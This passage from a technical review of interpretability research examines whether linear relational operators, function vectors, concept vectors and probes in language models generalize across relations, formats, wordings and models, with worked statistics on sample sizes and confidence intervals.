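For countries, the same explanation is much less plausible. If an operator's answers and the true objects were each spread evenly over 20 countries, unrelated answers would match 5% of the time. A high score across the country group would therefore have to come from information about the individual subjects. A researcher can calculate this expected match rate for every cell of the grid and subtract it from the score, which would make the gender and country groups comparable.

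Low scores can also mislead. An operator for capitals gets every currency wrong because it produces city names, even if the two relations have much in common inside the model. The age operators may have failed on one another's subjects because "lamb" and "84" are different kinds of answer. The grid is therefore evidence of specificity only where a wrong operator could plausibly have given the right answer.

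Relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer offer a better test. Rohweder and colleagues compared capitals with largest cities, and some of their operators' mistakes fit the idea of a broader property. The operators sometimes returned a city with a strong connection to the country that was neither its capital nor its largest city, such as Geneva for Switzerland or Paris for Morocco. Other mistakes don't fit this explanation, including those of operators that repeated the country's name.

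The results from recombined operators suggested that the offset captures the relation. The subject's hidden state also matters, because the offset for capitals got none of the 22 countries right when paired with information from the wrong subject. An operator for cities may therefore work on landmarks because its offset makes countries likely outputs and the landmark's hidden state makes one country stand out. Christ and colleagues transferred whole operators, so their grid can't separate the matrix's effect from the offset's. Repeating the cross-evaluation with only the matrices swapped would separate them.

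Real relations also overlap in their facts, which could make operators look broader than they need to be. Ravfogel and colleagues avoided this by training small artificial models on randomly matched relations that had nothing in common. A matrix that extracted something common to two relations would have failed in these models, but one matrix per relation recovered nearly every object. So linear operators can be specific to a relation, at least when a model has to learn unrelated facts. When the models were too small to store every fact, 78% to 84% of their wrong answers were the same subject's object for a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

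### Overlap from first tokens and from the fitting method

First-token scoring explains some of the strangest overlaps. Christ and colleagues say the first-letter operator succeeds on superlatives because many of them begin with the same token as the adjective. If a tokenizer splits "loudest" into "loud" and "est", an operator that only repeats "loud" is scored as correct. Similarly, in the copying group, a theorem's name often contains the mathematician's name, so an operator can copy it without any knowledge of mathematics.

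Years need a similar check, because the tokenizer in Rohweder and colleagues' main model splits 1743 into "174" and "3". Under that split, 1914 and 1918 share the first token "191", so an operator for the year the First World War started would pass as an operator for the year it ended, and vice versa. GPT-J uses a different tokenizer, so a researcher would have to inspect its tokens to know whether this happened in the grid. Shared first tokens are a poor explanation for the country group, because most country names begin differently.

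The method used to fit the operators could also matter. A crude operator may identify countries in general without distinguishing where a person was born from where they lived, and would then transfer more widely than a better one. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, found linear structure that Hernandez and colleagues' method missed. They trained a probe to reproduce the probabilities that the model gives to a few possible answers to a question about a text, using only the model's hidden state for the text without the question. For the tense of a sentence, the probe's error was about 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

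A model that gives every sentence the same probabilities would be trivially easy to reproduce, so Valer and colleagues also calculate a collapse score:

1 − H(average probabilities) + average H(probabilities),

where H is the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 1 if the probabilities never change. It is 0 if the model is certain of each answer and gives all the answers equally often. The same check would be useful for the gender relations.

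These results show that the choice of method affects what a researcher finds, but they don't show whether better-fitted operators would overlap less. A researcher could test this by fitting operators to the same relations with both methods and comparing the two grids. If the overlaps in the country group shrank with the more accurate method, the broad property would be partly a result of how the operators were fitted.

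### Neurons that serve several relations

The grid describes operators that researchers fitted, and the model might organise its computation differently. Liu and colleagues provided a separate check by switching off neurons in two Llama 2 models. They selected 3,000 neurons for each of 12 relations and tested 50 held-out facts per relation. Switching off 3,000 random neurons instead made little difference.

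In the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, the relations for mothers and fathers shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and switching off the neurons for fathers also impaired answers about mothers. But the two relations have many of the same subjects, which could explain much of the overlap. Occupations and playing positions, which have almost no subjects in common, shared 297 neurons, compared with about 11 expected for two random selections of 3,000. Relations with the same type of subject or object also shared many neurons, such as chief executives and fathers, whose objects are all people's names.

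So the neurons, like the operators, seem to follow broad categories to some extent. But even when two relations shared many neurons, switching off one relation's neurons did not reliably impair the other. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent pattern in these effects between the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, although both had the same training data.

### What four new relations can show

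Most researchers have far fewer than 47 relations to test. Suppose a researcher fits an operator on cities and tests it on four new relations, with 50 pairs each. The operator scores 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%.

Pooling the pairs gives 100 correct out of 200, or 50%. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus 7 points. This interval estimates how often the operator would succeed on further pairs from these four relations, mixed in equal numbers. Even for that purpose it is slightly too wide, because it ignores the fixed number of pairs per relation. Allowing for this reduces the margin to 5 points.

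The researcher probably wants to know how well the operator would do on other relations. For that question, the sample is the four scores. They differ from their average by 40, 30, −30 and −40 points, so their standard deviation is

√[(40² + 30² + 30² + 40²)/3] = 40.8 points.

Dividing the standard deviation by √4 gives a standard error of 20.4 points. With only four scores, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96. The margin is 3.18 × 20.4, or 65 points. The interval runs from −15% to 115%, which includes every possible average.

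More pairs would barely help, because nearly all of the spread comes from real differences between the relations. With 5,000 pairs for each of the four relations, the margin would still be about 64 points. More relations would help a great deal, as the following margins show. They assume 50 pairs per relation and the same standard deviation:

| New relations | 95% margin for the average score |
|---|---|
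| 4 | ±65 points |
| 10 | ±29 points |
| 20 | ±19 points |
| 40 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |

Even if limited to 200 pairs, the researcher would do better to test 20 relations with 10 pairs each, which gives a margin of about 20 points. Each relation's own score would then be very rough, however.

The average also hides the most interesting result, that no relation scored near 50%. The operator works on two relations and fails on two. If each relation is counted as a success or a failure, 2 successes out of 4 give a Wilson interval from 15% to 85% for the share of relations on which the operator works. That interval is still very wide, but it describes the results better than an average does, and the researcher can then ask what the two successful relations have in common.

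### Choosing the transfer sample

A researcher can get a much narrower interval by picking relations that resemble one another. Suppose the four new relations link landmarks, foods, languages and birthplaces to countries, and the operator scores 96%, 90%, 84% and 90%. The same calculation gives 90% plus or minus 8 points. This result supports a claim only about relations whose object is a country, and the operator could still fail on unlike relations, as it did in the earlier example.

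The researcher may want only that narrower claim. If so, they should define the group before testing and draw relations from it without looking at how the operator performs on them. Adding relations after a success, or redefining the group to exclude the failures, makes the interval meaningless.

Evidence for a claim about relations in general should come from several groups of relations, and similar relations should not count as separate cases. Relations from the same group tend to succeed or fail together, so the 20 relations that Christ and colleagues left out provide fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence. The correction for clustered pairs applies here too, with groups of relations in place of groups of pairs.

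### Where a finding should carry over

A claim about language models in general also needs evidence from a sample of models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that researchers study a few models and usually want to draw conclusions about many more, but seldom define that larger population or explain why their models represent it. Trott identifies a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and proposes using differences in these to predict which models a finding will hold for.

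A finding may carry over in some respects and not in others. Trott suggests five:

- Function: some component does the same job in both models.
- Position: it occurs in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Development: it appears at a similar point in training.
- Connections: it interacts with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: it occupies a similar region or has a similar geometric form in the model's weights or activations.

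Trott requires two mechanisms to perform at least the same function to count as the same. An operator for capitals in a second model would meet that standard even if it worked at a different depth.

Trott also expects some mechanisms to generalise better than others. The most likely to generalise are those that work directly on tokens and clearly help predict the next one, such as attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Researchers did not derive the function of these heads from an abstract human category. By that reasoning, a mechanism for "capital of" is less likely to generalise, because the relation comes from a database and a model may not need to separate it from other links between countries and cities.

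As a test, Trott studied attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions with different random starting parameters. The heads emerged at about the same time in every size, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The location of the heads varied more. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

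The timing result therefore carried over better than the location, but only within a narrow population of 36 models that belong to one family and learned from the same text. Trott deliberately chose this simple case because generalisation should succeed there if it succeeds anywhere. The study measured only where the heads directed their attention, not what they contributed to the models' predictions.

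Christ and colleagues' results cover fewer models but a wider range. They found groups of overlapping relations in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B have similar designs and the same training text, so the three models are closer to two independent cases than three.

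## Transfer to other wordings and formats

A finding can also fail to transfer when only the form of the question changes. For example, a researcher might build a function vector for antonyms from lists such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:" and then test it on multiple-choice questions or in French. If the vector works only on such lists, it is too narrow to count as a vector for antonyms in general.

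Researchers build a function vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over many prompts. Averaging removes what differs between the prompts, such as the individual words, and keeps what they have in common. That includes the relation, but also the language, the layout and the kind of answer the prompts call for. If all the prompts have the same format, researchers can't tell which part of the average comes from the relation.

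### Separating the relation from the format

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from neuroscience, uses prompts that vary in both relation and format. The researcher records one head's output for every prompt and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each pair of prompts also gets a label, 1 if they share a relation and 0 if they don't. The head's relation score is the rank correlation between the similarities and these labels. Its format score is calculated the same way, with a 1 for each pair that shares a format.

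Suppose there are two relations, antonym (hot, cold) and category (apple, fruit), each with one open question and one multiple-choice question. Each head outputs four numbers that respond, in order, to open questions, multiple-choice questions, antonyms and categories.

| Prompt | Output of head A | Output of head B |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 3, 0) |
| Antonym, multiple choice | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 3, 0) |
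| Category, open | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 3) |
| Category, multiple choice | (0, 3, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 3) |

For head A, the two open questions have a similarity of 9/10, because the format accounts for most of each output. The four prompts form six pairs:

| Pairs of prompts | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation, different format (2 pairs) | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Same format, different relation (2 pairs) | 0.90 | 0.31 |
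| Different relation and format (2 pairs) | 0 | 0 |

Head A has a relation score of 0 and a format score of 0.87. For head B, the scores are the other way round.

Head A's output still contains information about the relation, even though its relation score is 0. The output's third number is 1 for both antonym prompts and 0 for both category prompts, so a probe could identify antonyms perfectly in either format. The score doesn't reflect this because the format dominates the similarities. Subtracting each format's average output would remove the format's effect and make both antonym outputs (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5).

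The number of relations also limits the score. In real data, nearly all the similarities differ, so their correlation with a set of ones and zeros can't reach 1. If a share p of the pairs has the same relation, the maximum is √(3p(1 − p)), which is about 0.82 for three equally common relations and 0.60 for seven. So scores from studies with different numbers of relations aren't directly comparable.

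### Where abstraction worked and where it failed

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, applied RSA to Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tested five relations in three formats each, with 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format. Three of the relations were verbal: antonyms, categories and translation. For antonyms, the formats were open questions in English, open questions in French and multiple choice.

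They first examined function vectors, which were similar for open questions about antonyms in English and French. But the vectors from multiple-choice questions about antonyms were nearly at right angles to these, and resembled those from multiple-choice questions about categories. Using more formats to select the heads didn't help. 89% of the top 100 heads were the same when the researchers measured causal effects on antonyms in all three formats instead of only in open English questions.

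They then selected the three heads with the highest relation scores and summed their outputs to make a concept vector. For the same relation, concept vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. The best head had a relation score of 0.75, close to the maximum of 0.82. These results depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. With one example, the concept vectors grouped by format, and adding a second example produced the largest improvement. A concept vector could also match the right relation when the model's answer was wrong, so it doesn't simply reflect the answer.

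The models showed little sign of representing the other two relations, "previous" and "next", abstractly. One format asked for the item before or after another in a familiar list, such as the day after Monday. The other two asked for the letter or word before or after a star in a jumbled row. No head had a relation score above 0.16 for these tasks, although the maximum for two relations is about 0.87. The larger model still got 98% of the list questions and 62% of the jumbled rows right, and Opiełka and colleagues conclude that it used other strategies rather than a general concept of "next".

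They connect this with poor generalisation to unfamiliar alphabets. When prompts gave the larger model an alphabet and asked it to continue a pattern of letters, its accuracy fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to zero with heavily shuffled ones. But each alphabet seems to have had only 20 questions, so 35% means 7 correct answers.

The failure may also reflect the choice of tasks more than a lack of abstraction. Naming the day after Monday requires recalling a memorised order, whereas finding the letter after a star requires using the positions of symbols in the prompt. Both tasks use the word "next", but a model could reasonably treat them as different relations. The antonym prompts differed much less from one another. A fairer comparison would present the questions about familiar lists in French and in multiple-choice format. The researchers also acknowledge that their method looks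 only for linear representations and could miss others.

The positive result is therefore based on three relations, three formats and two closely related models, and the negative result is based on two relations in the same models.

### Heads with large effects and heads that ignore format

The same researchers tested more relations and models in a follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026). The seven relations were antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in open English questions, open questions in another language and multiple choice, with 50 prompts per relation in each format, or 1,050 altogether. The four models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

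They ranked every attention head in two ways, by its causal effect on the right answer and by its relation score from RSA. They measured the causal effect in the same way as for function vectors and averaged it over the relations and formats.

The table shows how many heads ranked in the top 100 on both lists. The last column gives the overlap expected if the two lists were unrelated, which is 100² divided by the model's number of heads.

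| Model | Shared heads in top 5 | In top 20 | In top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The heads with the strongest causal effects were therefore not the ones that best tracked the relation across formats. A test for causal effect can't replace a test for invariance, or vice versa. The two properties are still related, since the top 100 lists overlap about three to seven times as much as chance would predict, and both kinds of head tend to occur in similar layers.

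The function vectors in Llama 3.1 70B depended heavily on format. Those from the same format had an average similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven relations. Concept vectors averaged 0.55, so they also retained some information about the format. The function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice questions required a word instead of a letter as the answer, so the difference between letters and words can't explain the grouping.

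Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open and multiple-choice questions. The heads could still contain information about the relation that a linear method could read the same way in both formats, although Opiełka and colleagues infer from the angles that they don't. Head A in the small example has a similarity of only 0.10 between formats, yet a linear method can identify antonyms from its third number in both. Removing each format's average before comparing the vectors would be a better test.

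Their own experiments suggest that the heads do share something across formats. When they inserted a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into open English questions, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points on average. Moving outputs from open French to open English questions raised it by up to 41 points, but moving them from open to multiple-choice questions had almost no effect. In all six combinations of formats, the five most effective heads included at least one of the usual function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads.

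### Moving the vectors to another format

The researchers tested whether the vectors could change the models' answers by writing prompts that mixed two tasks. Each prompt had three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, then two examples of translation from English to French, then a new word. The models tended to translate it. The researchers added a vector for the first relation and measured the change in the probability of that relation's answer.

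The table shows which token gained the most probability in Llama 3.1 70B when the new word was "salty".

| Prompts used to build the vector | Antonym function vector | Antonym concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open, French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

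The token "su" is probably the beginning of "sucré", French for "sweet". The opening bracket matches the start of the answers in the multiple-choice prompts. The function vector therefore carried over French in the first case and the multiple-choice layout in the second.

Other relations and models showed a similar pattern, though less clearly. Function vectors usually had larger effects than concept vectors when the formats matched, but often lost much of that effect when the formats differed, especially if they were built from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. In the larger models, function vectors built from French prompts made French translations more likely, but those built from Spanish prompts did so almost as much. These vectors therefore seem to contain a general signal to answer in a foreign language rather than one specific to French.

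The researchers repeated the test with Spanish prompts, mixing Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors built from English prompts now favoured the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). This is good evidence that the vectors convey something like "give the antonym" and that the prompt determines the language.

In the earlier study, concept vectors built from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect on this kind of task. For the follow-up, the researchers selected heads using a wider set of relations. They also used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the strength of the vectors, picking the settings with the best average effect across all formats. Either change could explain the improvement. The tuning also probably makes the results for antonyms somewhat too favourable.

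They also compared the models' full predictions after adding vectors from different formats, and found that the predictions differed less with concept vectors. But a weak vector would score well on this measure whether or not it captured the relation, since a vector with no effect would leave the predictions identical. The gains for "sweet" are more convincing because the concept vector strongly changed the answer in all three cases.

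In the 2025 study, concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples. The 70-billion-parameter model answered correctly about 58% of the time with function vectors, but only 2% with concept vectors. For the smaller model, the figures were 50% and 14%. Concept vectors therefore seem to help a model do a task that the prompt already suggests, but rarely get it to do the task otherwise.

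Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation and the function-vector heads apply it, or that the concept-vector heads might provide a separate backup route. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could switch off the concept-vector heads and check whether the outputs of function-vector heads in later layers change.

Of these studies, the follow-up gives the strongest evidence of transfer across formats, but it covers only seven relations, three formats and four models from two families. A claim about formats in general therefore has a sample size of three, however many prompts each format has. The researchers also selected the heads using all seven relations and all three formats. A stricter test would leave one format and one relation out of the selection, then check whether the concept vectors still work for both.

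### Fitting a new probe for each wording

Valer and colleagues tested whether their probe, which learns to reproduce the model's own answers, can still read a relation when the question changes. Their four datasets cover language (20 possible answers), tense (three), whether a sentence is an opinion or a fact (two) and whether it is true (two). Each dataset has about 8,000 to 10,000 sentences, and they held out 20% for testing.

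In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes agreed closely with the model's answers. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed answers and false matches, ranged from 0.88 to 0.98, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Probes trained on shuffled states scored between 0.05 and 0.49. Language and tense were easy to read in the early layers, while truth and opinion were easiest to read in the middle layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the result for opinions means little because the model's probabilities barely changed between sentences.

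Valer and colleagues varied the question for only two of the four relations. They asked for the language of a sentence in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese, and asked about truth with three pairs of answer words. The F1 scores in the middle layers were:

| Question | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Language, asked in English | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Language, asked in Italian | 0.90 | 0.51 |
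| Language, asked in Spanish | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Language, asked in Chinese | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Truth, True or False | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truth, Valid or Invalid | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Truth, Yes or No | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The choice of answer words made little difference in these layers, but it mattered more in Gemma's early layers. The language of the question had a larger effect, especially in Gemma.

In GPT-J, changing the English wording made little difference to the operators that Hernandez and colleagues estimated. Across their four templates for capitals, faithfulness varied by three points, and edits succeeded between 92% and 94% of the time. Scores for sports ranged from 78% to 81% under three templates, and superlatives scored 92% and 93% under two. The comparison, which also includes occupations, covers four relations, 12 templates and one model. Valer and colleagues' comparison covers two relations,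 seven versions of the questions and two models.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the capital templates mattered less than the language of Valer and colleagues' questions. The templates changed only the English wording, whereas an Italian or Chinese question also changed the language of the possible answers. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the pairs that GPT-J answered correctly, so the model's errors did not count against the operator. Valer and colleagues kept every sentence, including those for which Gemma named the wrong language. Gemma's F1 score against the true languages was only 0.59 even with the English question. The models and methods differ too, so the papers don't show which difference matters most.

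Like Hernandez and colleagues, Valer and colleagues refitted for each wording, so their result doesn't show that one probe works across wordings. In their study, the hidden state comes from the sentence alone, so rewording the question changes the answers that the probe learns to reproduce but not the state. A direct test of transfer would keep the probe trained on "True" and "False", count its "True" as "Yes", and compare its predictions with the model's answers to the yes-or-no question.

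### Training the vector itself

Researchers can also improve an ordinary function vector by training it on further word pairs. In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) left the model's parameters unchanged and adjusted only the numbers in the vector, so that adding it to layer 12 made the right answer more likely. They tested GPT-2 Medium, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

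The paper's main set has 118 relations, but the tests of fine-tuned vectors cover only some of them. Simple relations such as "capital of" and "plural of" have from about 40 to more than 500 test pairs each. Another 79 come from SemEval, a dataset of more abstract relations such as cause and effect, and have only three to five test pairs each. Each SemEval relation had 10 training pairs and the simple relations had from about 20 to roughly 250, although the paper gives the number as "about 20 word pairs".

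The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on new pairs when the prompt contained only the subject. For SemEval, an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's five most probable tokens.

| Model | Simple relations: no vector | Original vector | Fine-tuned vector | SemEval: no vector | Original vector | Fine-tuned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1% | 17% | 62% | 1% | 11% | 46% |
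| GPT-J | 5% | 54% | 87% | 9% | 30% | 61% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13% | 68% | 89% | 8% | 43% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 66% | 90% | 11% | 33% | 61% |

The averages for simple relations seem to cover six relations, because GPT-J's score without a vector matches the score in a comparison limited to those six. The SemEval average covers 79 relations, so it is informative about that set as a whole. But each relation has only four test pairs, which means its score can change only in steps of 25 points.

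These gains show that a small amount of training can produce a much more effective vector. They are weaker evidence about what the model represents by itself, because the vector is trained only to produce the right answers. For relations such as a person's sport, the vector could succeed partly by making common answers more likely, so these scores also need to be compared with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Vectors that started from random numbers generally did worse after the same training, which suggests that the original function vectors contained something useful.

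Kang and colleagues also gave the models ten examples with shuffled answers, then added the vector. In GPT-J, accuracy was 41% without a vector, 84% with the original vectors and 88% with the fine-tuned ones. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 18%, 71% and 81%. The fine-tuned vectors were trained on prompts without examples, so this is evidence that they also work when the prompt contains misleading examples.

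Kang and colleagues also ran a more ambitious test, using analogies such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?" For each problem, they combined the vectors for all 118 relations into one, weighting each by how well it predicted the second word of the complete pair from the first. They adjusted the weights using 2,430 other analogies. On 40 problems whose two pairs came from different subject areas, this raised GPT-J's score from 42.5% to 61%, again counting an answer as correct if it was among the five most probable tokens. Because there were only 40 problems, the 95% interval around 61% is wide, from about 46% to 75%.

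Kang and colleagues also tested 374 problems from SAT exams and preparation materials. GPT-J's score rose from 33% to 49%, but Llama 2's rose only from 52% to 56%, with a standard deviation of 9 points between runs. They say that neither set of problems shares relations with the training data, but some of the problems seem close to it. For example, one of the 40 problems in the other set links an army to a soldier, and the SemEval relations used for training include several between wholes and their parts.

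The analogy test covers four models and one new format, but it changes the format and the relation together and builds a different vector for each problem, so it can't show how well a single relation's vector transfers. To test that, a researcher could train a vector for antonyms on open-ended English questions, then add it without further training while the model answers the same questions in French and in multiple-choice format.
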